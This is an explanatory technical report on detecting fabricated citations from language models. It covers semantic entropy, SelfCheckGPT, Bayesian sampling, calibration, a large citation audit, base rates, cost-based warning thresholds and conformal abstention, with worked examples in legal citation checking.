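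A matching error can easily move a citation several rows down the table. If one of the three matching answers spells out "Federal Reporter, Third Series" and the program treats it as different, the group sizes become 2, 1, 1 and 1. The entropy rises from 0.95 to 1.33, and agreement falls from 3 in 10 to 1 in 10. This error does little harm because the citation is false and already looked suspicious. But suppose a model cites *Zicherman* correctly in all five answers, giving the official citation three times and the Supreme Court Reporter citation twice. The entropy should be 0, but a program that doesn't recognise parallel citations will calculate 0.67.

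Both measures also leave out the citation being checked. If a brief cites page 1339 and all five samples give page 762, the entropy is 0, even though every sample contradicts the brief. In *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025) call the spread of a whole batch "global" uncertainty and the score of one answer relative to the batch "local" uncertainty. The local score is more useful for checking an existing citation. Its simplest version is the share of samples that match the citation, which is 0 for this brief.

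Phillips and colleagues compute a global score for the set of answers and a local score for each answer, without grouping the answers first. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and can be treated as a point in space. The global score is the volume that the points span, and an answer far from the rest gets a high local score. This method avoids a yes-or-no decision about which answers match, and it did as well as or better than earlier methods on short general questions. It may suit citations less well, since two citations that differ only in the page number could have very similar embeddings.

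### Semantic entropy

The entropy in the table treats each group's share of the samples as its probability. Kuhn and colleagues defined semantic entropy using the model's own probabilities:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c$ is a meaning, and $P(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of all answers with that meaning. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If each wording counts separately, the entropy is 0.94. Grouping the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

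The program can't list every possible answer, so it uses the ones it has sampled. It adds up the probabilities within each group and rescales the totals to sum to one. Longer answers have lower probabilities because more factors go into the product. OATML corrects for this by averaging the log-probability over the tokens, which it says works in practice but has little theoretical justification. Kuhn and colleagues had estimated the sum by averaging the logarithms over the groups without weighting them by probability. OATML added the weighting and got much better results.

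Many commercial providers don't share their models' probabilities. For these models, OATML offers "discrete" semantic entropy, which uses each group's share of the samples, as in the five-answer example. It performed about as well as the full version in OATML's tests, even though it needs only the text of the answers.

### Tests on general questions

None of the main tests of semantic entropy used citations. Kuhn and colleagues took about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA and drew ten answers per question from OPT, Meta's open model family. With the largest model tested, at 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the ten samples contained an average of 3.89 different meanings when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but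 only 0.66 on CoQA.

OATML's 2024 study in *Nature* tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. It used 400 questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. Some questions came with passages, which the researchers withheld because the models made too few errors when given them. Each model gave one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which GPT-4 marked as right or wrong, and ten more at a temperature of 1 to calculate the entropy. GPT-3.5 judged which answers implied each other.

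Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, so the grouping accounted for much of the benefit. P(True), which shows the model several of its answers and asks whether one of them is true, scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the models' internal activity scored 0.687. These figures count every kind of error, including errors a model repeats consistently, which semantic entropy is not designed to catch.

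The models in the original comparison are now several generations old, and later tests have narrowed semantic entropy's lead. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer models. On Mistral-Small-24B, P(True) beat discrete semantic entropy on all four question sets when entropy was computed from two samples, but lost on all four when entropy was computed from five. On Llama 2, P(True) was worse than guessing. OATML had noticed that P(True) improved with model size and expected it to become more competitive.

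Semantic entropy may not be the best way to score sampled answers. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) compared methods on five open models and six question sets. An estimate of how many different meanings the model could produce ranked highest, and most of the alternative entropy formulas also ranked above both versions of semantic entropy. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) had already found that estimating the number of meanings could work better than more complicated methods. But several of the entropy formulas in *SENECA* scored within 0.001 of each other, so the choice among them hardly matters.

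Repeated samples may not always be necessary. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) measures how evenly the model spreads its probability at each token of a single answer. The score combines the average of this measure over the answer with its value at the most uncertain token, after comparing both with answers known to be right. Across ten models and eight question sets, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that draw several samples. This could suit citations, because the most uncertain token might well be the page number. But the method needs token probabilities, which ordinary chatbots don't show, so their users still need repeated samples.

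### Scoring each sentence with SelfCheckGPT

Semantic entropy scores one question at a time. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, wanted to score every sentence of a longer text. Their method generates the text once at temperature 0, then 20 more times from the same prompt at temperature 1. It compares each sentence of the first text with all 20 samples. In the version that worked best, a language model reads a sample and answers yes or no to whether it supports the sentence. The score for sentence $i$ is

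$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

where $x_i^n$ is 0 if sample $n$ supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't and 0.5 if the reply is unusable. If 18 of 20 samples fail to support a sentence, it scores 0.9.

Manakul and colleagues tested five comparison methods. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences for accuracy by hand. The table below shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Guessing would score 73.0, the percentage of sentences with an error, so the figures look more impressive than they are.

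| Version | Comparison with the samples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Similarity to the closest sentence in each sample, using embeddings | 82.0 |
| Question answering | Whether each sample gives the same answers to multiple-choice questions about the sentence | 84.3 |
| Word frequency | How rare the sentence's least common word is in the samples | 85.6 |
| Entailment | How strongly each sample contradicts the sentence, according to DeBERTa | 92.5 |
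| Prompt | Whether a language model says each sample supports the sentence | 93.4 |

GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5 at best, and the two strongest versions did better without using those probabilities. A harder test was to find the completely wrong sentences in passages that were not wholly invented. On that test, guessing scored 29.7 and the prompt version scored 53.2.

The word-frequency version takes the least compute, and it may suit citations better than you would expect from its score. An invented page number would often be the rarest word in the sentence, because the other samples would give different numbers. *SelfCheck-Eval* extends this version by pooling the counts of words with very similar meanings, which should help with paraphrases but not with page numbers.

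The researchers also replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. This raised the score of the prompt version, which was the best version, from 53.2 to 65.3 on the harder test. The correlation between its scores for whole passages and the human labels rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

SelfCheckGPT would flag many genuine citations, a problem that is partly hidden when the method is used on biographies. Sampled passages about the same person nearly always share some facts, but samples of a legal argument can cite different real cases. Repeating a request for sources and comparing the answers has the same problem.

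### Splitting a long answer into claims

OATML's method for long answers avoids this problem by asking about each claim separately. A language model breaks the text into single factual claims, then writes six questions that each claim would answer. It is instructed to avoid yes-or-no questions and not to give away specific facts from the claim. The original model answers each question three times, and the program calculates the discrete semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. The claim's score is the average entropy over its six questions.

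When the original claim is grouped with the new answers, a model that consistently contradicts it no longer gets a score of zero. For example, if three new answers agree with each other but not with the claim, the groups have sizes 3 and 1, and the entropy is 0.56. To handle refusals, the program sets the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown".

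OATML tested this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of which were wrong. The method had a clearly higher AUROC than either P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The main source of error was questions that missed the point of the claim. Good questions should be easier to write for citations, because their fields already suggest what to ask. However, the procedure takes a lot of computation, since six questions with three answers each add 18 answers for every claim.

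### Temperature

Temperature changes the score even when the model's knowledge stays the same. In the earlier example, three candidate page numbers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 1, two samples match 46% of the time and the true entropy is 0.90. At temperature 0.5, they match 65% of the time and the entropy is 0.59. Scores are therefore comparable only at the same temperature, and a cut-off chosen at one temperature will give more or fewer warnings at another.

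If the sampling temperature is too low, a model repeats its guesses so consistently that they look like knowledge, and if it is too high, the model makes mistakes even about facts it has memorised. Kuhn and colleagues got their highest AUROC on TriviaQA at 0.5. OATML later used a temperature of 1 and reported that the method was not particularly sensitive to such details. Neither result shows which temperature is best for citations, where a single wrong digit changes the answer.

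Users often cannot set the temperature. Consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT have no control for it, and OpenAI fixes it for some reasoning models, including o3 and GPT-5, even when programmers access them through its API. You can still run a consistency check on such a model, as long as its answers vary. A sensible precaution is to try the check first on a few citations you have invented. If the model gives identical details each time for all of them, its agreement on other citations is little evidence that they are real. Because the provider can change the settings without notice, you would need to repeat this test from time to time.

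### How many samples to draw

A small sample usually understates the entropy because it misses some of the possible answers. If a model chooses evenly among twenty page numbers, the true entropy is 3.00 nats, but five samples can give at most 1.61. In McCabe and Huang's simulations with ten samples, the typical error from simply counting groups was 1.39 nats when there were more than ten equally likely answers.

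Statisticians have a standard way to estimate what is missing, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The probability that the next answer will be new is roughly the share of answers that have appeared exactly once. For groups of 3, 1 and 1, that is two in five, or 0.4. The Chao–Shen formula uses this estimate to correct the entropy:

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_c \frac{\hat{p}_c \ln \hat{p}_c}{1-(1-\hat{p}_c)^n}$$

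Here $n$ is the number of samples, and $\hat{p}_c$ is the group's share multiplied by 0.6 to leave room for unseen answers. The denominator is the chance that an answer with this probability would appear at least once in $n$ samples. For the five answers, the estimate rises from 0.95 to 1.49. McCabe and Huang's own formula, SENECA, estimates the missing probability differently and reduced the typical error in their simulations from 1.39 to 0.49.

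These corrections improve the entropy estimate much more than they improve error detection. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which stays mostly the same even when all the high scores are understated. The corrections also do nothing when all the samples agree, because no answer has appeared exactly once, so the estimated missing probability is zero and the entropy stays at zero.

Unanimous answers are also weaker evidence than they look. If a model gives its most common answer 80% of the time, five samples will all match that answer about a third of the time, and ten samples about a tenth of the time. More samples can distinguish this model from one that gives the same answer 99% of the time.

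The benefit of extra samples tails off quickly. The correlation between SelfCheckGPT's passage scores and the human labels was 0.76 with 4 samples and 0.78 with 20. OATML used ten samples in its main experiments but recommends about five for ordinary use. It estimates that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer, including the comparisons. Five answers need up to 10 comparisons and ten answers need up to 45, although grouping usually reduces this. A program can compare volume and page numbers with very little computation, so most of the computation goes into answering the repeated questions. At five answers per question and one question per citation, a brief with 30 citations would need 150 answers.

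### Bayesian and adaptive methods

If you just count groups, two identical answers and ten identical answers both have an entropy of zero. A Bayesian method distinguishes them. It starts with a range of possible distributions over the answers, updates it after each sample, and reports the average entropy of the distributions that remain plausible. If there are three possible answers and every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely at the start, the expected entropy falls from 0.78 after two identical answers to 0.63 after five and 0.47 after ten.

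Ciosek and colleagues applied this idea to semantic entropy. Their method uses 200 example questions to estimate how many meanings are typical, so it doesn't require the number of possible meanings as an input. It also uses token probabilities. If the model gave one sampled answer a probability of 0.7, the group of answers with that meaning must have a probability of at least 0.7, which rules out many distributions after a single sample.

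The method can also decide how many samples to draw. After each answer, it calculates the uncertainty of its entropy estimate and stops sampling when that uncertainty falls below a chosen limit. It therefore uses few samples on easy questions, which leaves more for hard ones. Ciosek and colleagues matched the AUROC of the earlier semantic entropy methods with 59% of the samples.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, added a way to find different answers faster. Their program identifies the tokens that matter most to an answer's meaning, replaces one with another that the model considered likely, and lets the model continue from there. In a citation, the program might replace the first digits of the page number and have the model generate the rest. It gives these forced answers less weight so that they don't distort the estimate.

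Both papers tested three open models on four sets of general questions. The table shows the average AUROC over the twelve combinations in each paper:

| Paper and method | 2 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ciosek and colleagues: counting groups | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Ciosek and colleagues: Bayesian | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Sun and colleagues: semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Sun and colleagues: adaptive Bayesian | 0.80 | 0.86 |

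In both papers, the Bayesian method with two samples did about as well as the older method with five. With five samples, its advantage was smaller. Sun and colleagues' figures are higher partly because they drew three answers to each question and counted the question as a hallucination if any answer was wrong. A model that varies its answers is more likely to fail this test, which favours any method that measures variation. Llama 2 got 98.5% of the SimpleQA questions wrong by this definition, so its AUROC of 0.959 on that set depends on very few right answers.

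Both methods need token probabilities, and Sun and colleagues' method also has to force the model to continue from a chosen token, which most hosted chatbots don't allow. With text alone, you can still use the basic Bayesian formula or stop sampling early when the answers clearly conflict. Stopping early when they agree is riskier, because if the model strongly associates a false page number with a case, an adaptive method stops just as early as it would for the correct number.

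## Calibration and the choice of a warning threshold

If two of three samples give the same page number as a citation, the citation gets a confidence score of 67%. This score is the share of samples that match, not the probability that the citation is real. Among all citations with that score, the share that are real could be 90% or 30%, depending on the model and how often it fabricates. Scores are well calibrated when they match the share of citations that are real, so that 67% of the citations with a score of 67% are real.

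A detector can rank citations well without being calibrated. Halving a calibrated detector's scores, for example, would leave its AUROC unchanged but make its confidence too low. Conversely, if 77 of 100 citations are real, a detector that gives each of them a confidence of 77% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it scores them all the same.

### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of calibration in deep learning, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is the expected calibration error, or ECE. You sort the citations into groups with similar confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that are real. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by group size:

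$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share real}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of citations in group $b$, and $N$ is the total. Suppose you check 100 citations with three samples each, use the share of matching samples as the confidence, and then look up every citation:

| Matching samples | Confidence | Citations | Real | Share real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
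| 3 of 3 | 100% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 10 points |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 8 points |
| 1 of 3 | 33% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 37 points |
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 50 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20, and the AUROC is 0.73. Confidence is too high when all samples match. It is much too low when none match, because models often can't recall the details of real sources.

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, give a clear example of good ranking with poor calibration. They tested GPT-4o on SimpleQA, where it answered 27% of questions correctly, and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, where it answered 93% correctly. Each score below compares ten sampled answers:

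| Score | SimpleQA AUROC | SimpleQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

Both scores ranked answers better on SimpleQA but were much better calibrated on HotpotQA, probably because they tend to be high everywhere, which is accurate only when the model is nearly always right. An average confidence of 85% with an accuracy of 27%, for example, would give an ECE of 0.58. Wrong answers to the same question, such as two wrong dates, often have similar embeddings, which would explain why embedding similarity was so overconfident.

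A low ECE can be a poor reason to choose a detector. In one test of the small model Llama-3.2-1B, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.29 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.16 for BSDetector, which combines agreement among samples with the model's own judgement of its answer. But SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.80, while BSDetector's was 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

### Recalibrating on labelled examples

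Once you have looked up some citations, you can use the results to correct the scores. In the table of 100 citations, you would replace a confidence of 100% with 90%, 67% with 75%, 33% with 70% and 0% with 50%. The ECE on those citations falls to zero, while the AUROC stays at 0.73 because the order of the scores doesn't change. On new citations the ECE would be somewhat higher, since a group of ten or twenty gives only a rough estimate.

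Isotonic regression is a more flexible version of this correction. It fits a step-shaped curve to the labelled examples, with the condition that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Platt scaling instead fits a smooth curve with only two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

where $s$ is the original score and $p$ the corrected probability. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested both methods on mathematics questions, using token probabilities as the scores. On a hard question set, Llama-3.1-8B was right 35% of the time, and the ECE of its answer-token confidence was 0.62. Isotonic regression reduced it to 0.06. Fifty labelled examples were enough for a substantial improvement.

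Another approach is to train a classifier on several scores at once, as Chauhan and colleagues did with agreement measures, token probabilities and the model's own assessments. The best classifier beat the best single score on AUROC in 30 of 32 combinations of model and question set, and its ECE never exceeded 0.06. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.87 and an ECE of 0.05. Simple classifiers needed only about 100 to 200 labelled answers, and classifiers that used only the text of the answers did nearly as well on short questions.

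Fifty or a hundred labels may not be enough for citations if fabrications are rare. When 5% of citations are fabricated, 50 labelled examples contain only two or three fabrications. Ma and colleagues similarly found that easier sets of mathematics questions needed more labelled examples because the models made fewer mistakes on them. You could label a larger share of the suspicious citations, but you would then have to weight the results to reflect how common suspicious citations are.

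No monotonic correction can separate citations with the same score. A fabricated citation that a model repeats in every sample therefore gets the same corrected probability as a real citation that the model has memorised.

### Why a correction may not carry over

The corrected probabilities depend on how common fabrications were among the labelled citations. In the table, 23 of the 100 citations are fabricated. All three samples match for 45 of the 77 real citations (58%) and 5 of the 23 fabricated ones (22%). Suppose you apply the correction to a model that fabricates half its citations, and that these two percentages stay the same. The probability that a citation with three matching samples is real is then

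$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.58}{0.5 \times 0.58 + 0.5 \times 0.22} = 0.73$$

The correction would still give 90%. In practice, the two percentages would probably change as well, since models differ in how consistently they repeat their guesses.

Ma and colleagues measured this problem by applying corrections fitted to one model or question set to another. A correction fitted to Llama's answers on an easier set reduced its ECE on a harder one by 0.21. A correction fitted to the harder set increased ECE on the easier one by 0.19, because it sharply lowered high scores on questions that the model usually gets right. Transfer between models was sometimes worse. Isotonic regression fitted to Qwen's answers increased Llama's ECE by 0.46 on the same questions, while the reverse transfer made almost no difference.

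A change of field can also damage the ranking. *Pinocchio* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.271 for a trained detector tested on fields excluded from its training. About 100 labelled answers from the new field restored calibration, but the AUROC stayed lower than it was for new models. This is expected, because recalibration changes what the scores mean without improving their order.

Chauhan and colleagues had more success transferring a classifier between closely related tasks. When they trained it on one question set and used it on another from the same domain, the AUROC fell by at most 0.03. They did not test transfer between domains or models, which would be harder for citations. A detector calibrated on computer science papers may be wrong about medical papers, and we have even less reason to trust it on court decisions.

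Calibration also depends on the prompt. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, found that misleading passages often made models consistently wrong with low measured uncertainty. A correction fitted to questions without added context might therefore fail if you paste in a brief that already contains a false citation.

### Comparative tests of uncertainty estimators

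Several 2026 studies compared large numbers of detectors, but none used citations. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested 24 methods that need only a model's text output. They used four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and four sets of questions, with five samples for methods that required repeated sampling. No method was best in every test, but methods that compare several candidate answers generally did well, as did hybrids that combine different signals.

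DiNCo, a hybrid method, prompts the model for its confidence in its answer and in several alternatives. If the model gives 90% confidence to the page number in its answer and 80% to a different one, the two add up to more than 100%, so DiNCo scales the first down. It then averages the result with a measure of agreement among samples. This could help with citations because a model that gives high confidence to several page numbers for the same case probably hasn't learned the right one.

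*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 estimators on four tasks, using two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B. It ranked the estimators on each task and used Kendall's tau to measure how similar the rankings were. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across tasks on the same model, the average tau was only 0.09 to 0.13, so knowing the best estimator for one task was little help in finding the best one for another.

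In one task, which resembles a question about an invented case, the researchers asked the models about things that don't exist and counted it as an error if a model accepted the false premise. The rankings also differed between models on this task, with a tau of 0.30. Methods based on contradictions between samples, which were useful for short factual questions, did less well. Results from trivia questions may therefore not apply to fabricated citations, although all three models are old and newer ones may behave differently.

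On a task that tested whether answers were faithful to a supplied text, a simple baseline, the length of the answer, predicted Llama 2 13B's errors with an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the uncertainty estimators.

Chauhan and colleagues found that repeated sampling works better than token probabilities for factual recall on some models. On SimpleQA, the best score based on Gemini 2.5 Pro's token probabilities for a single answer had an AUROC of only 0.54, close to chance, compared with 0.85 for agreement among samples. For GPT-4o, both approaches scored 0.84. Whether a single answer is enough may therefore depend on the model.

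A detector can also achieve a high AUROC by catching errors that a reader would notice anyway. Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the detectors flagged openly expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. A reader already knows to doubt an answer such as "I'm not sure, but it may be page 1339". If the test set contains many such answers, the AUROC will overstate how well the detector finds confident fabrications, which matter most.

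### What recurring citations were worth in a large audit

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, an audit M. Z. Naser published in March 2026, is the largest test of repetition on citations themselves. Naser asked ten models for papers on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. The free-recall prompts requested at least eight papers and told the model to cite only those it was confident existed. Each model received each prompt three times. Naser collected 69,557 citations and searched for them in three databases.

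| Where a title appeared | Share that matched a real publication |
|---|---|
| One of a model's three runs | 28.6% |
| Two or three of the runs | 88.9% |
| One model only | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
| Three or more models | 95.6% |

These figures work like the corrected probabilities described above, with recurrence as the score. At face value, a title that recurs in a second run is about three times as likely to be real as one that doesn't. Agreement between models seems to be even stronger evidence that a title is real, although some models are closely related. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of the titles that either produced, compared with 15–25% for most pairs.

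The percentages refer to distinct titles, not to the 69,557 citations, so a paper that the models cited forty times counts only once in the table. Naser does not give the number of titles in each row, so you can't calculate how many real papers the repetition test would discard.

Some of the citations may also have made the test too easy. Naser asked the models for papers from memory, but also gave them lists of candidate papers and had them choose five. A model that picks from a list will name real papers, and several models will often pick the same ones. The audit's overall hallucination rate was 41.7%, lower than the rate for either type of memory prompt (55.0% for "seminal" papers and 74.1% for recent ones), so the total probably includes citations chosen from lists. If the recurrence figures also include these citations, those figures overstate how well repetition identifies real papers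 among citations recalled from memory.

The matching rule has a larger effect. Each citation received a score out of 100, with 60% of the weight on words shared between the titles, 20% on authors and 20% on the year. Naser counted a citation as real only if it scored at least 80. To test the rule, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 225 citations, 75 from each of three score ranges:

| Matching score | Counted as | Judged real on the web |
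|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | Real | 75 of 75 |
| 65–79 | Hallucinated in the main results | 71 of 75 |
| Below 65 | Hallucinated | 8 of 75 (10.7%) |

The middle row matters most because 58.3% of the citations that Naser counted as hallucinated were in that range. If the web searches were accurate and the samples representative, about 60% of all the citations counted as hallucinated were real. Lowering the cut-off to 65 reduces the overall hallucination rate from 41.7% to 17.4%.

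The same rule probably affected the recurrence figures. A model that misremembers part of a real title may word it differently each time, so each version appears in only one run and fails to match the database. If 60% of the unmatched titles in each row were real, about 71% of the titles seen in one run would be real, compared with 96% of those seen in two or more. This calculation is rough because Naser doesn't break down the unmatched titles by recurrence, but it suggests that failure to recur is much weaker evidence of fabrication than the 28.6% match rate implies.

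Recurrence may also partly measure how well known a paper is. The median matched paper had between 359 and about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while the typical median in the four fields was 50 to 100, so most of the real papers were unusually well known. The two models with the highest medians, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, also had the lowest hallucination rates, while the two with the lowest medians were among the models that hallucinated most. The results of Xu and colleagues suggest the same.

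This evidence does not establish that recurrence works only for famous papers. Testing that would require comparing real and fabricated titles on equally obscure subjects, or reporting recurrence separately for papers with few citations. Until someone does this, it is safer to treat a recurring title as probably real than to treat a non-recurring one as probably fabricated, particularly if the topic is obscure.

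Naser also trained a classifier that needs no repeated answers or database. It uses 27 features of the citation's text, such as the number of authors and the length of the journal name. Its AUROC on a model excluded from training averaged 0.83, ranging from 0.67 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.92 for GPT-4o-mini. The classifier was trained on labels produced by the same matching rule, so some of the citations it flags may be real papers with missing or wrong authors.

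### How common fabrications are

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if fabrications are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 citations are fabricated, and the detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the real ones. It raises 80 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so fewer than half of the 170 warnings are right. The other 830 citations pass, including 20 fabrications.

About 2.4% of the citations that pass are therefore fabricated, down from 10% before the check. This sounds low for one citation, but a document usually contains several. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passed citations is fabricated is

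$$1-\left(\frac{810}{830}\right)^{20} \approx 0.39$$

The results change greatly with the share of fabrications, even if the check stays equally accurate:

| Fabricated, per 1,000 | Warnings | Warnings that are right | Fabrications among passed citations | Chance of at least one in 20 passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 7% | 2 of 893 | 4% |
| 100 | 170 | 47% | 20 of 830 | 39% |
| 300 | 310 | 77% | 60 of 690 | 84% |
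| 500 | 450 | 89% | 100 of 550 | 98% |

A user who switches to a more accurate model will see more false alarms for each fabrication caught. The user may then ignore warnings, even though the citations that pass without one are now more likely to be real.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a brief on an obscure point may contain several fabrications while a brief on settled law contains none. Such clustering lowers the chance that a particular brief is affected but increases the number of fabrications in the affected briefs. The 830 passed citations would fill about 41 briefs of 20 citations each. If errors were independent, the 20 fabrications among these citations would affect about 16 briefs. If the fabrications came four to a brief, they would affect only five.

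### Setting the threshold by cost

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a fabrication than to raise a false alarm. If a miss costs $k$ times as much as a false alarm, and $p$ is the probability that a citation is fabricated, a warning is worthwhile when

$$k\,p > 1-p, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Of the 100 citations in the table, 10% are fabricated when all three samples match, 25% when two match, 30% when one matches and 50% when none do. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the warning threshold is 33%, so a warning is justified only when no samples match. If a miss is five times as bad, the threshold falls to 17%, and a warning is justified unless all three match. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 9%, which is below the 10% rate for citations where all three match, so every citation is worth looking up.

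This calculation requires calibrated probabilities. If you used the raw score of 100% for the unanimous citations, you would put their chance of being fabricated at zero and never look them up, however harmful a miss might be.

Of the 1,000 citations, 830 pass the check, including 20 fabrications and 810 real ones. Under the rule, looking up all 830 is better than looking up none if missing a fabrication is more than 40.5 times as bad as an unnecessary lookup. For a lawyer, a lookup takes a few minutes, while a fabricated case in a court filing can lead to sanctions, so the ratio is probably well above 40. A check with these error rates could therefore help the lawyer decide which citations to look up first, but would not justify skipping the rest. A student compiling a preliminary reading list might reasonably accept the 2.4% risk that a passed citation is fabricated.

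### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods use labelled examples to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee that the error rate will not exceed a limit the user chooses. In conformal abstention, the system passes a citation only if its score meets the threshold, and otherwise abstains by sending it for lookup.

If you want at most 10% of passed citations to be fabricated, you can choose a threshold, apply it to new citations, and look up those that pass. If the true rate were 10%, the chance that 29 passed citations would all be real is $0.9^{29}$, or about 4.7%. So 29 passed citations without a fabrication let you say with 95% confidence that the rate is under 10%. If one is fabricated, you need 46 in total. For a limit of 1%, you need 299 with no fabrications. If you try several thresholds on the same examples, you also have to correct for having had several chances to succeed.

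The guarantee holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or poor. With poor scores, however, the method has to send most citations for lookup to stay within the limit, so it saves little work.

Guarantees differ in which error rate they cover. Some methods limit the share of passed citations that are fabricated, which is 20 of 830 in the earlier example. Others limit the share of all citations that are both fabricated and passed, which is 20 of 1,000. The second limit can be misleading if few citations pass. If only 20 of the 1,000 passed and all 20 were fabricated, that rate would still be 2%.

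All these guarantees assume that the labelled citations and the new ones come from the same source, so that if you shuffled them together, you couldn't tell which were which. The model, prompt, temperature, number of samples and mix of subjects have to stay the same, and the labels have to be correct. A model update can therefore invalidate the threshold without any visible sign. Citations from the same brief also tend to be right or wrong together, so 299 citations from ten briefs provide less evidence than 299 from separate briefs.

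The limit applies on average, not to each citation or subject. A system could meet a 1% limit overall even if 10% of the citations it passes on maritime law are fabricated, because many of its users ask about constitutional law, where it makes almost no errors. A separate threshold for each subject would solve this, but each would need its own labelled examples.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) shows that a threshold set on questions from one source can be too strict for another. One model could answer 28.8% of the questions on a multiple-choice test when its threshold was set on a different multiple-choice test, compared with 69.5% when it was set on the same test. Qwen and Gemma could answer none of the questions with the transferred threshold. Between two sets of open questions, which are closer to citation queries,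 no transferred threshold allowed any answers, even after the researchers added labelled examples from the new set.

In these tests the transferred thresholds were too strict, which wastes effort but lets no errors through. A threshold can also be too loose if the model repeats its fabrications more consistently in the new field than in the old. A law firm would therefore need to look up a few hundred court citations that its own model produced in its areas of practice before relying on such a threshold, and to repeat the work whenever the model changed.

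## When the model repeats the same fabrication

A consistency check estimates how a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. It doesn't measure whether an answer is true, so it can't catch a false answer that has most of the probability. Suppose a model gives a false page number a probability of 0.95. Five samples will all contain that number 77% of the time ($0.95^5$), and the citation will then pass the check. If the false number has a probability of 0.5, all five samples will contain it only 3% of the time.

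More samples give a better estimate of this probability. If five samples all match, you can be 95% confident that the model gives the answer a probability of at least 0.55. With 20 matching samples, this lower bound rises to 0.86, and with 100 it rises to 0.97. These bounds only describe how likely the model is to give the answer, so even 100 matching samples don't help you tell whether the case exists.

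An example shows where extra samples stop helping. Suppose a model produces 100 real citations and 100 fabricated ones, and you ask for each page number again. The model gives the cited page a probability of 0.95 for all the real citations and for 10 of the fabricated ones. For the other 90 fabrications, the probability is 0.5. A citation passes only if every sample matches it:

| Samples | Real citations that pass | Fabrications at 0.5 that pass | Fabrications at 0.95 that pass | Fabricated share of those that pass |
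|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 23 | 9 | 26% |
| 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 | 12% |
| 10 | 60 | 0 | 6 | 9% |
| 20 | 36 | 0 | 4 | 9% |

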